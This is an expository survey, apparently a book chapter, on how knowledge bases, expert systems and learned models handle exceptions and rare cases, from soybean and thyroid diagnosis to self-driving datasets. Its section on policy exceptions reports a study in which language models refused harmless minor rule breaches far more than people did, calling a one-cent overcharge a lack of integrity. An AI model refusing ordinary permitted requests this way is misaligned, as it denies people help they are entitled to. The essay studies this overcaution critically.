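A generic is a statement such as "birds can fly", which people accept although penguins and newly hatched birds cannot fly. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues noted in *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) that large knowledge bases of everyday facts contained many generics but rarely listed the exceptions. A program that reasoned from them could conclude that a penguin can fly because it is a bird. Even when people wrote knowledge down by hand, they often recorded a rule without its exceptions.

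Allaway and colleagues used a language model to supply the missing exceptions. Their program took a generic such as "Birds can fly", found narrower kinds such as penguins, and wrote an opening such as "Penguins can't". It then forced GPT-2, a small model even at the time, to finish the sentence with "fly" or a related word. Two filters trained on people's judgements removed false and irrelevant results. For about 650 generics, the program produced 6,297 exceptions and 12,562 examples that fitted the rule. When people rated the output, its precision was 12.8 percentage points higher than the much larger GPT-3's, which had only a few examples to follow.

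The result suggests that text-trained models contained many exceptions that they did not reliably produce without guidance. But people designed the templates that guided GPT-2, and the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show how current models would perform. It also measured whether a program could state exceptions, which is easier than noticing that one applies while following an instruction.

### When a policy should give way

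In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people in the United States and 13 language models to decide, yes or no, whether to grant requests that would break a policy. They wrote ten scenarios and varied how badly the request would break the policy over six levels. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but to pay no more than $10, and the shop charges between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level.

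When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought it. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7 per cent accepted the return, although the policy required shirts to be in their original condition. People became stricter as the breach grew. 59.6 per cent approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6 per cent refused one 15 miles outside it.

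The models mostly refused at every level. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. Asking GPT-4o to apply an ethical theory hardly helped. It argued that paying one cent too much could upset the friend or show a lack of integrity. Longer reasoning helped much less here than it did with recalling facts. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average difference between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

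Further training on people's answers worked better. The researchers trained some models on yes-or-no answers alone and others on answers with the person's explanation. The table shows how much the models' refusal rates differed from people's, on average, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
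| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from one scenario, tested on others | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 explanations per scenario worked better than training it on 303 yes-or-no answers, although the two tests did not cover exactly the same scenarios. After training on explanations, the model usually bought the flour, with reasons such as "It's only a penny more". For Gemini, which was trained on 303 examples of either kind, the yes-or-no answers worked slightly better. The study's claim that explanations were critical therefore holds for only one of the two models. Explanations may help most when there are few examples, as they do in ripple-down rules.

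Training on one scenario also made the models behave more like people in the others, whereas a ripple-down correction stays local. Such transfer would be dangerous if it simply made a model more lenient everywhere, but DiSorbo and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the models had not merely learned to refuse less often. Oddly, Gemini came closer to people on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on, which suggests that differences of a few points in the table mean little.

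People's answers are not always right. The participants were not specialists, and the researchers accept that strict rules are better where an exception could have serious legal consequences. The forced choice also ruled out the sensible option of ringing the friend. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its refusal rates may not match those of current models. The study is still good evidence that a model can apply a rule where most people would not, even with plenty of text about trivial overcharges and damaged goods in its training data.

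### Training on generated text

Text on the web increasingly comes from language models, and developers also generate text for training. Rare facts can disappear when new models train on this text. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 100,000, and a developer trains a new model only on 100,000 documents written by the old model. Even if the old model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that none of the documents contains the fact is 37 per cent, as it was for the driving data. In that case, neither the new model nor later models trained only on its output can learn the fact. If each model trains only on the output of the one before, the chance that the fact has gone is about 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten, while a fact that appears in half the documents is almost certain to survive.

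Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of deterioration "model collapse". *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes it as later models losing information about the tails of the original distribution or drifting away from that distribution. Real models can lose rare material faster than the example suggests, because they do not reproduce frequencies perfectly. When Li asked GPT-5 to write questions of varying obscurity, about 82 per cent fell into the two easiest levels, regardless of the difficulty requested. A model with 7.6 billion parameters could answer questions on those levels.

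The main reply is that developers can keep the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when generated text accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that adding new real data in each training round also prevents collapse.

However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on an accumulated mixture of real and model-generated data did worse than models trained on real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist in mixtures. These results conflict less with the more reassuring ones than they seem to, because researchers define "collapse" differently. For example, errors can stop growing from round to round but still settle at a higher level than with real data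 alone.

Adding generated text to a training collection can dilute a rare exception, even if the repair manual that records it stays in the collection. If a developer adds ten batches of generated text, each as large as the original collection, and none of them mentions the exception, its share of the data falls to an eleventh of what it was. Its weight in the training loss falls by the same factor, unless the developer gives the original text more weight.

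## Direct comparisons of expert-built and learned systems

Researchers can find out what each approach misses by giving both the same cases, but few have done so. Ben-David and Frank explain why in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*. Companies keep good commercial systems secret, unsuccessful ones rarely reach the literature, and most organisations will not pay to solve the same problem twice. The published comparisons may therefore be unrepresentative. The ones described here predate today's language models and compare rules written by experts with rules and small models learned from tables of data, so both kinds of system worked from much the same information about each case.

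### Soybean diseases

The best-known comparison is an experiment that Michalski and Chilausky published in 1980. They wanted a program to diagnose soybean diseases in Illinois, and obtained two sets of rules for it. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made their diagnoses. A learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported how both sets did on 340 cases.

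| | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those named | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases named | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the right disease first in about 88 more cases than the experts' rules. With the experts' rules, the program still included the right disease among its candidates nearly every time, so those rules contained enough knowledge to recognise most of the diseases. They were much worse at telling one disease from another, perhaps partly because of how the program scored them.

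Each expert's rule listed main signs and confirming signs, and the program calculated

score = 0.8 × (average match on main signs) + 0.2 × (average match on confirming signs)

Michalski and colleagues worked through the example of a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. The plant has all the main signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so powdery mildew scores 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, and the pathologists said that a plant without that sign probably has some other disease. But the program averages the conditions, so this sign counts as only one of the seven main conditions for downy mildew. The plant meets the other six, and downy mildew scores 0.79. The program reports every disease within 0.2 of the best score, so it names both.

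The researchers also tried using the lowest match instead of the average. That would have eliminated downy mildew in this example, but averaging worked best for the experts' rules overall. They chose the scoring method and the minimum score for a diagnosis by experiment, separately for each set of rules. If they used the same 340 cases for this, both sets of results probably overstate accuracy a little.

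The learned system also depended on experts. Pathologists had diagnosed the cases that the program learned from, and a team that included pathologists chose which signs to record, preferring those a grower could easily report, so the program did not have to discover which features of a plant mattered. The experts evidently supplied suitable attributes here, though Bloomfield doubted that they always could. The result suggests that the pathologists' diagnoses contained knowledge missing from the rules they stated, as one would expect if some of their skill was tacit.

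### Checking the soybean rules

Some of the experts' rules may also have contained simple mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried to repeat the analysis with data from a public repository. The expert rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten of her cases, so she reversed the condition. The expert, the engineer or a typist could have made this mistake, and any of them could have corrected it easily.

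The expert's rule and the induced rule also disagreed about phyllosticta leaf spot. The expert's rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The repository's cases matched the induced rule, but a second file from Michalski's group matched the expert's. Edwards could not tell which was right. If the repository's rainfall entries were wrong, a test on cases from the same source would mark the induced rule correct for reproducing the error.

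The repository's data had other faults. In 144 cases the stem was marked normal although the plant had fallen over (lodging), which counts as a stem abnormality. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Correcting these contradictions made little difference to her overall results. But she could not reproduce the published figures even for simple rules, and suspected that the repository's data did not come from the original experiment. The second file was not the original either, since it had 17 cases of every disease and did not separate training cases from test cases.

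Her note is still useful because it gives results for each disease. The table below shows the results for her version of the experts' rules, with diseases grouped by how many test cases each had.

| Test cases of each disease | Number of diseases | Correct disease among those named | Average number of diseases named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 80% | 1.5 |
| 24 | 2 | 69% | 1.5 |
| 48 to 52 | 4 | 97% | 4.3 |

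The experts' rules did no better on the diseases with fewer cases than on the others, and appear to have done worse. Some of the difference comes from how many diseases the program named for each case. For phytophthora rot, one of the four diseases with the most cases, it named more than eight of the 15 possible diseases on average, so it was very likely to include the right one. For the other three, it named fewer extra diseases but did equally well.

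No similar breakdown is available for the induced rules, but they failed to rank the right disease first in only eight of the 340 cases. If the original test had the same mix of diseases, and all eight failures were among the 90 cases of the nine least represented diseases, the rules would still have ranked the right disease first in about 91 per cent of those cases. But they could also have missed eight of the ten cases of a single disease.

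None of these diseases was rare in the training data. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), which describes the repository's file, lists 290 training cases of the 15 diseases, with 10, 20 or 40 of each. Such round numbers suggest that somebody selected the cases instead of taking diseased plants as growers found them. Selection was sensible for teaching a program to tell the diseases apart, but the experiment therefore did not test learning from data in which some diseases hardly appear.

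### Thyroid diagnoses

The Garvan Institute's thyroid records allow a comparison between learned systems and a knowledge base designed to hold exceptions. An expert built that knowledge base's ripple-down rules by correcting one wrong diagnosis at a time. Gaines and Compton reported results from 9,514 cases, the first 8,000 for building rules and the other 1,514 for testing them. Their results for the hand-made rules and for ID3, the decision-tree program, came from an earlier study by Mansuri and colleagues.

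| Method | Number of rules | Error rate | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's ripple-down rules | 550 | 2.8% | 42 |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% | 41 |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% | 35 |

With a test set of this size, chance alone typically moves an error rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so the three methods were about equally accurate. Induct needed far fewer rules than the expert, though each of its rules tended to have more conditions.

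Gaines and Compton thought induction should do better than an expert in this setting, because the expert added each rule in response to a single wrong diagnosis, while Induct could use the statistics of all relevant cases to choose a condition. They still considered experts useful, since a new project may have an expert long before it has 8,000 cases.

They also tried different limits, from 5 to 100 per cent, on the probability that a condition added to a rule improved it only by chance. A limit of 37.5 per cent, far above the usual 5 per cent, gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. This fits the contact-lens demonstration, in which a strict limit would have discarded correct exceptions, although some of the extra conditions on the thyroid data may have been harmless coincidences.

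Gaines and Compton did not report errors by diagnosis, so their comparison does not show which of some sixty diagnoses each method missed. If a diagnosis applies to one patient in a thousand, the test set would contain one or two such patients on average, and missing two would add only 0.13 points to a method's error rate. Induct's 35 errors could include every case of about 23 diagnoses this rare, while the expert's 42 errors might be spread evenly over common diagnoses, or the reverse might be true. The figures therefore support the claim that learned rules matched an expert's on average, but not that both sets of rules covered the same exceptions.

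### Ten years of thyroid cases

The test cases also came immediately after the training cases in the file, and the error rates on the two were similar, so Gaines and Compton inferred that both came from the same population. The population did change over the ten-year Garvan collection, which has 43,472 cases from late 1979 to early 1990. Gaines and Compton used Induct to derive rules from each of its eight blocks of 5,434 cases, and tested them on the next block.

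| Rules from block | Tested on block | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.34% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.72% |
| 3 | 4 | 8.15% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.26% |
| 5 | 6 | 3.85% |
| 6 | 7 | 3.86% |
| 7 | 8 | 3.79% |

The rules from each block were wrong on at most 1.6 per cent of that block's cases, but at worst they misdiagnosed about 440 patients in the next block. A developer who knew only the 2.31 per cent from the other test would have expected far fewer misdiagnoses.

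Keeping the old cases and adding new ones worked better in the later years. Gaines and Compton also rebuilt the rules after every 500 cases, using all the data up to that point, and tested them on the next 500. Errors declined after the disruption of 1984 and were below 2 per cent by the end of the series.

Gaines and Compton did not report how an expert's rules, maintained or unmaintained, performed on the same blocks, so this experiment does not show that learned rules do worse than an expert's. An expert who heard beforehand about the hospital's new procedures might have revised some rules on the day the procedures took effect, whereas Induct needed cases that reflected them. But experts may not foresee how a new procedure will change the results they see.

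### Credit ratings

Ben-David and Frank had a rare opportunity to test a commercial expert system, which a leading financial institution in Israel had used to rate applicants for consumer loans. For each of 390 applications, they had the system's rating and the correct one, out of ten possible ratings. They compared the system with dozens of learning methods from Weka, a free collection of machine-learning software, all on default settings. They tested each learned model only on applications left out of its training.

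The most accurate model, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes, gave the right rating to 48.7 per cent of applicants. The expert system was right for 43.3 per cent and ranked twenty-first. But the difference was only 21 applicants, and no learned model was significantly more accurate than the expert system. With so few cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage of a few points, so it doesn't establish that the two approaches were equally good.

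The ranking changed when Ben-David and Frank used Cohen's kappa, which allows for ratings that are right by chance. If *h* is the share of correct ratings and *c* is the share expected by chance, given how often each rating occurs and how often the system assigns it, then

κ = (*h* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The last column below comes from solving this formula for *c* using the published averages.

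| Method | Correct ratings | Kappa | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 48.7% | 0.329 | about 24% |
| Decision stump | 47.7% | 0.266 | about 29% |
| Expert system | 43.3% | 0.312 | about 18% |
| Always the commonest rating | 29.2% | 0 | 29% |

On this measure the expert system came third. The decision stump uses only one attribute of each applicant, so it could assign only two or three of the ten ratings and had to be wrong about everyone who deserved another. It still gave more correct ratings than the expert system, because it concentrated on common ratings. The expert system apparently spread its answers more widely, which lowers accuracy when they are wrong but is the only way to get an uncommon rating right. Ben-David and Frank did not publish results for each rating, so it isn't known how many uncommon ratings the expert system got right.

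Ben-David and Frank also had the learning methods predict the rating as a number, and measured the average distance from the correct one. The expert system's average error was 0.090 and the best learned model's was 0.072. Seven learned models were significantly better than the expert system. Ben-David and Frank gave this result less weight because the ratings have an order but no exact distances between them. That is a fair objection to averaging distances, but counting only exact matches ignores the order, so rating an applicant one step too high counts as just as bad as rating them eight steps too high. A lender would care about the difference, so the learned models' advantage on this measure deserves more weight than they gave it.

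The institution spent several months and a couple of person-years building the expert system, while Ben-David and Frank produced dozens of models of similar accuracy in a few days, without adjusting any of them to the problem. However, the institution had no suitable data when it began. The 390 cases were collected during construction to test the expert system. The experts also felt more comfortable with rules they had defined themselves.

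Ben-David and Frank had expected the learned models to do better, because learned models had done better in most of the comparisons they found. In one, at the US Census Bureau, a method that classifies each case by its closest past examples was more accurate than an expert system. In another, a neural network did better than an expert system at quality control. The exception was a study by Musen of medical diagnosis, which reported that an expert system did better than traditional statistical methods.

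### How much data expertise replaces

In *An Ounce of Knowledge Is Worth a Ton of Data* (1989), Gaines set out to measure how much data a particular piece of expertise can replace, which comparisons of finished systems do not show. He listed several levels of help an expert might give, from a complete set of correct rules, through well-chosen cases, to access to records with irrelevant attributes and wrong decisions. He then measured how many cases Induct needed at each level to recover the correct rules.

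He used the 24-row contact-lens table from the earlier demonstration. A program drew rows at random, changed a set percentage of the decisions and added irrelevant attributes with random values. It supplied more and more cases until Induct found the correct rules, and repeated this with ten sets of data at each level. The first and last averages below are from the earlier demonstration. The rows between them show the effects of wrong decisions and irrelevant attributes separately.

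| Quality of the randomly drawn cases | Average number needed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, relevant attributes only | 90 | 43 |
| 10% wrong decisions | 123 | 49 |
| 25% wrong decisions | 326 | 159 |
| 1 irrelevant attribute | 160 | 77 |
| 2 irrelevant attributes | 241 | 125 |
| 5 irrelevant attributes | 641 | 352 |
| 10% wrong decisions and 1 irrelevant attribute | 1,970 | 1,046 |

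An expert who could identify five irrelevant attributes would therefore save about 550 cases without stating any rules, more than the roughly 240 saved by correcting a quarter of the decisions. Gaines considered this support for elicitation tools that focus on finding relevant attributes, such as those based on the repertory grid.

The effects also compounded. Wrong decisions alone added 33 cases and an irrelevant attribute alone added 70, but together they added nearly 1,900. This is probably because an irrelevant attribute lets the program fit a wrong decision. If the records list the wrong lenses for a patient who happens to have an unusual value for that attribute, a rule based on the value fits the data perfectly, and the program needs many more patients before it can reject the rule.

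The precise figures are not a reliable guide to other problems. The results at each level varied widely, and with only ten sets of data, the average of 1,970 entries has a standard error of about 330. Gaines said it was not yet apparent how the results would generalise. The ratio in the paper's title is also too large. Induct needed at least six entries at every level, so the largest saving was a factor of about 330, whereas a ton contains at least 32,000 ounces.

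Gaines's method has one advantage over the other comparisons because it required Induct to recover all the correct rules, including the three exceptions. A set of rules that missed one exception would be wrong about one row in 24 and would score nearly 96 per cent on a test of average accuracy, but it counted as a failure in his experiment. Real exceptions, however, may be much rarer than one row in 24.

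### What a comparison of rare cases would require

A comparison would have been more relevant to rare cases if it had covered the last four of the 19 classes in the soybean file. *Large Soybean Database* lists six training examples each for two of them, four for herbicide injury, and one for injury by the weedkiller 2,4-D. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Soybean (Large)* (1988), earlier work had used only the first 15 classes, and "folklore" held that the other four had too few examples to justify including them. Mooney (1990), in *why various soybean databases*, also noticed that the original article reported only 15 diseases, and wondered why.

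Leaving out a class with only one example is reasonable in a study of learning methods, but it removes the cases where an expert's knowledge would be most likely to make a difference. A plant pathologist might well be able to describe the damage that 2,4-D does to soybeans, while a learning program would have to generalise from one plant. Nobody reported testing such a description, so whether it would have worked is unknown.

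Including such a class in the test would not have settled the matter, because one or two examples provide almost no evidence. Suppose one system recognises 80 per cent of patients with a certain disease and another recognises 60 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, researchers need about 80 patients with the disease for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the disease affects one patient in a thousand, finding that many would require about 80,000 randomly chosen patients. The ten-year Garvan collection would contain only about 43 such patients.

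Researchers could collect cases of the disease specially for the comparison, but the source of the cases can bias the result. Using cases that an existing expert system got wrong will favour the learned system, and vice versa. Published case reports are also a problem, because the expert who wrote the rules may have read them, or a model's training data may include them. New cases that arrive after both systems are finished avoid these problems but take the longest to collect.

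Even a test on new cases covers only the exceptions that occur during it. An expert may have supplied a rule for an accident that happens once in thirty years. A two-year trial would probably include no such accident, so the expert system's results would be the same whether the rule was right or wrong.

Pooling the rare diagnoses would make them easier to study. If forty of the sixty thyroid diagnoses each applied to one patient in a thousand, the 1,514 test cases would include about 60 patients with one of them. Researchers could compare how many of these patients each method diagnosed correctly, though they could not say which method was better at any single diagnosis. They could do this with the existing test cases by counting each method's errors by diagnosis.

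## Adding rare cases and changing the training objective

A developer who knows that a system misses some kind of case can collect more examples of it, or change the training so that the existing examples count for more. Self-driving car companies collect many additional examples, and some have described how.

### From a failure to a retrained model

Motional, a self-driving car company, describes on an undated page how it adds rare cases to its training data, using the example of pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. Engineers search the driving logs for moments when the software failed to recognise such a pedestrian or badly predicted what they would do. The search is a database query that combines several attributes, and it can run again whenever the cars bring back new data. Human annotators label the scenes where the detector missed someone, but a perception program on the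 company's servers can label those where only the prediction was wrong. Once there are enough examples, the engineers retrain the models. They can then put the new models into the cars if results have improved on both a special set of pedestrian cases and the overall test data.

Both tests are necessary because an overall score can hide a failure on one kind of pedestrian, and the special set would not show that the new model had become worse at recognising cyclists. The special set and the training clips also have to come from different drives, or the same person may appear in both.

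Even a good search returns mostly irrelevant clips when the case is rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million clips in the logs show a person lying in the road. A search that finds 90 per cent of these, and wrongly selects one in a thousand of the others, returns 90 useful clips and about 10,000 useless ones. Someone has to look through them all before labelling can start.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor that automates more of the procedure. It finds a failure, generates a possible explanation, and searches for similar scenes to test it. In the company's example, the driving software overlooked several hazards, and the proposed explanation was that it gave too little priority to small, low objects that blended into the road. If the software also fails on similar scenes, Meteor selects them for training. Testing the explanation this way is a sensible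 precaution against generalising from one odd clip, but Mobileye gives no figures for how often the explanations are right or how much the retraining helps.

### Rare objects and difficult objects

Both companies start from a known failure. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) instead tests ways of finding unusual objects that nobody has described in advance. The Waymo researchers used a detector that locates vehicles from laser measurements. They trained it on the 10 per cent of their data that they treated as labelled, then chose 1,268 more objects, about 3 per cent of the remainder, for people to label. An automatic program could label the rest.

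Their main method measures how crowded the neighbourhood of each object is. The detector represents an object by a list of numbers, *x*, and similar objects have similar lists. A second network, called a normalizing flow, learns a reversible transformation that turns these lists into new ones, *z*, which follow a standard bell curve. The density at *x* is then

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(d*z*/d*x*)|

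The first term decreases as *z* gets further from the centre of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. The rareness score is −log *p*(*x*).

If length were the only feature, and vehicles averaged 4.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the transformation would be *z* = (*x* − 4.5)/0.5. A seven-metre van would have a *z* of 5, and its rareness score would be 5²/2 = 12.5 higher than that of a vehicle of average length. The real method applies the same idea to many features together, and their distributions need not be bell-shaped.

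A more common approach is to choose the objects a model is most uncertain about. Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting values, and measured the variance of the scores they gave each object. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.1, which is high. An oddly shaped trailer in full view could get these scores, but so could an ordinary car almost hidden behind a van. Training on more of these trailers would help the detectors agree, while training on more hidden cars would help much less, because the measurements of a hidden car contain too little information. Jiang and colleagues call objects like the trailer rare and objects like the hidden car hard.

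They tested this distinction by discarding uncertain objects that were at least 50 metres away or had 200 or fewer laser points. They used vehicles at least seven metres long as a known rare group.

| How the objects were chosen | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Most disagreement among the detectors | 13.7% |
| Most disagreement, without distant or poorly visible objects | 24.6% |
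| Lowest density | 30.6% |
| Lowest density, without distant or poorly visible objects | 31.9% |

Labelling the objects chosen by the last method raised average precision on large vehicles from 43.6 to about 57. Average precision accounts for both missed objects and false detections. A detector trained with human labels for everything scored 60.2, and the researchers' detector matched that score when they doubled the labelling to 6 per cent. Choosing objects that the detector got wrong did not help, even though the researchers used the true labels to identify them, because most of these objects were simply difficult.

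The study reported no results for unusual pedestrians, and large vehicles are easier to describe than most rare things. A few of the rarest objects were labelling mistakes, so low density does not exclude bad data. The method scores only objects that the detector has found. If the detector misses a man lying in the road, he gets no score and nobody will send that image for labelling. A search by description might find him, but only if someone thinks to describe him.

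### Generated and simulated cases

If the logs contain only five clips of a rare case, a developer can generate more. Mobileye's second tool, Genario, creates artificial but realistic-looking scenes based on a failure found by Meteor, varying the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Huang and Ramanan generated artificial pedestrians for the same purpose in 2017 and used a second network to select those that looked most real.

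Even when generated scenes look real, a detector may learn to rely on some trace of the generating program that people do not notice. The developer therefore has to train one model with the generated scenes and one without, and compare them on real cases that neither has seen. Mobileye has published no such comparison for Genario.

Simulators that let a model drive also have to be realistic in other ways. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA on one of its driving models, describes tests in a simulator called AlpaSim. The simulator builds a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive, then renders what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a slightly different path. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so a driver behind does not react when the simulated car brakes.

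The images also become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path. NVIDIA therefore excluded any event in which the car was more than four metres from that path. This is reasonable, but it removes the large swerves that an emergency may require. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* notes similar problems with simulators generally, as images from the widely used CARLA simulator differ greatly from real camera images, and newer methods that reconstruct real scenes are resource-intensive and prone to visual errors.

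A generator can produce many variations of the cases it starts from, but changing the weather around a mattress will not produce a person under a coat. Mobileye also deliberately leaves out what it calls "black swan" events, combinations of conditions too unusual to recur. A developer can request a new kind of scene, perhaps from an expert's list. But if the generator was trained on driving footage, that footage may include too few people on the ground for it to generate convincing images of them.

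### Giving a rare group more weight

Without any new examples, a developer can change the weights in the training loss, which normally follow how often each group appears. Reweighting multiplies each group's share π of the data by a chosen weight *w*:

*L* = *w*₁π₁*L*₁ + *w*₂π₂*L*₂ + …

If *w* is 1/π, all groups count equally, however many examples each has.

In this invented example, 99 per cent of the people in the data are standing and 1 per cent are on the ground. Training can adjust only one setting, *s*, which ranges from 0, where the detector relies on an upright outline, to 1, where it relies on other cues. The detector misses 2 + 10*s*² per cent of standing people and 10 + 50(1 − *s*)² per cent of people on the ground. Training sets *s* to the value that minimises the weighted average of these two percentages.

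| Objective | Best *s* | Standing people missed | People on the ground missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.05 | 2.0% | 55.3% |
| People on the ground weighted 10 times | 0.34 | 3.1% | 32.1% |
| People on the ground weighted 99 times, so that the groups count equally | 0.83 | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Lowest miss rate for the worse-off group | 0.91 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Among 10,000 people, a model trained with the tenfold weight finds about 23 more of the 100 on the ground than one trained with the ordinary average, but misses about 110 more of the 9,900 who are standing. If the weight is raised from 10 to 99, the model finds another 21 people on the ground but misses about 580 more who are standing. If the data matched the road and every miss did equal harm, the ordinary average would be the best choice because it leads to the fewest misses in total. A higher weight makes sense if people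 on the ground are more common on the road than in the data, or if missing them does more harm, perhaps because they cannot get out of the way.

The last row of the table is what group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, aims for. It chooses the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. In practice, training keeps a weight *q* for each group and updates it after every step:

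*q* ← *q* × e^(η*L*), then divide all the weights by their sum

Groups with a high loss *L* gain weight, and η controls how quickly. If η is 1 and one group's loss stays one unit above another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step. The developer does not have to choose the weights, but the method can concentrate on a group whose loss is high only because its labels are wrong or its images are too dark, a fault it shares with uncertainty-based mining.

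Logit adjustment corrects for frequency at the end instead. A classifier gives each class *y* a score, or logit, *f*, and normally picks the highest. With logit adjustment it picks the class with the highest value of

*f* − τ ln π

where π is the class's share of the training data. If τ is 1, this amounts to dividing the class's probability by its share. Suppose a detector gives an object in the road a 2 per cent probability of being an animal and a 98 per cent probability of being debris, and animals make up 0.1 per cent of such objects in training. Dividing by the shares gives 20 for "animal" and 0.98 for "debris", so the detector now answers "animal". If its probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong about 98 of every 100 objects like this one. That might be acceptable if the car only slows down, but not if it brakes hard. The developer can also put the adjustment into the training loss,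 by adding τ ln π to each score, which forces the model to separate rare classes more clearly.

Reweighting and group DRO require someone to have labelled the groups in the training data. Logit adjustment usually works with whole classes, so it can raise the score of "pedestrian" but not specifically of fallen people. To target fallen people, the developer first has to do the sort of searching and labelling that Motional describes.

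### When the model fits every example

In the invented example, one setting has to serve both groups, so a better fit to one means a worse fit to the other. A large network can often fit both perfectly, and the loss weights then have little effect, because a loss of zero multiplied by 99 is still zero.

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the effect is similar. With two classes, let *m* be the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. Once *m* is large, the loss is about e^(−*m*), and weighting it gives

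*w*e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when training has pushed them to 50. If a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, long enough training leads to the same boundary however the examples are weighted. The fixed shift in logit adjustment also loses its effect as margins grow during training. By then, the network may have memorised the 100 training examples of people on the ground and still miss a new one.

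Strong regularisation can keep the example weights effective by preventing the network from fitting every example. Stopping training early has much the same effect. The earlier finding that weight decay harms rare groups applies when the groups keep their natural weights. In that example, a group with one example in 10,000 had its own parameter, which settled at 0.09 instead of 1. If the groups count equally, the same penalty leaves both groups' parameters at 0.998. However, the rare group's parameter would still depend on few examples, so any errors in them would also carry more weight.

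Another remedy is to retrain only the last layer, which combines the features the network has detected into a final score. The developer keeps the rest of the network fixed and refits this layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The network must not have trained on these images, so that their losses are not already close to zero. If the network detects shoes and hands but its last layer relies mainly on the upright outline, a few hundred images may be enough to correct this. Retraining the last layer does not help if the outline kept the network from learning to detect shoes and hands in the first place.

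If the data contain no cases of some kind, π is zero for that kind. There are then no examples to weight, ln π has no finite value, and group DRO has no loss to measure.

### Collections of long-tail driving

Developers outside the large companies have few rare cases to train or test on, so several companies have released collections of them. Waymo's has 4,021 driving clips. Xu and colleagues devised a new scoring method for it, because comparing a model's planned path with what the car did is misleading if several responses were reasonable. Trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a danger, a breach of the law or a slow reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model that stays close to one of these paths gets that path's score, and a model that strays far from all of them gets 4.

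Training on the collection raised the score of Waymo's basic model on an internal test only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans raised it to 7.39. Xu and colleagues gave no margins of error for these gains, so the scores are weak evidence that training on about 2,000 long-tail clips makes much difference to such a model.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of driving clips, built by researchers at Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, that adds explanations in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty, and human experts checked those rated 5 or higher, confirming about 82 per cent. A clip with an unusual object was included only if the object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. The collection has 20,000 clips of 20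 seconds each. Models drafted and people checked the annotations, which cover where things are, why the car acted as it did, and how risky other actions would have been.

*Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026), Motional's June announcement, describes nuReasoning as the first and largest collection of its kind. According to Huang and colleagues' own comparison, Impromptu VLA, an earlier collection of long-tail driving with written reasoning, has 144 hours of driving to nuReasoning's 105. nuReasoning has more annotated moments, with 247,000 to Impromptu VLA's 80,000.

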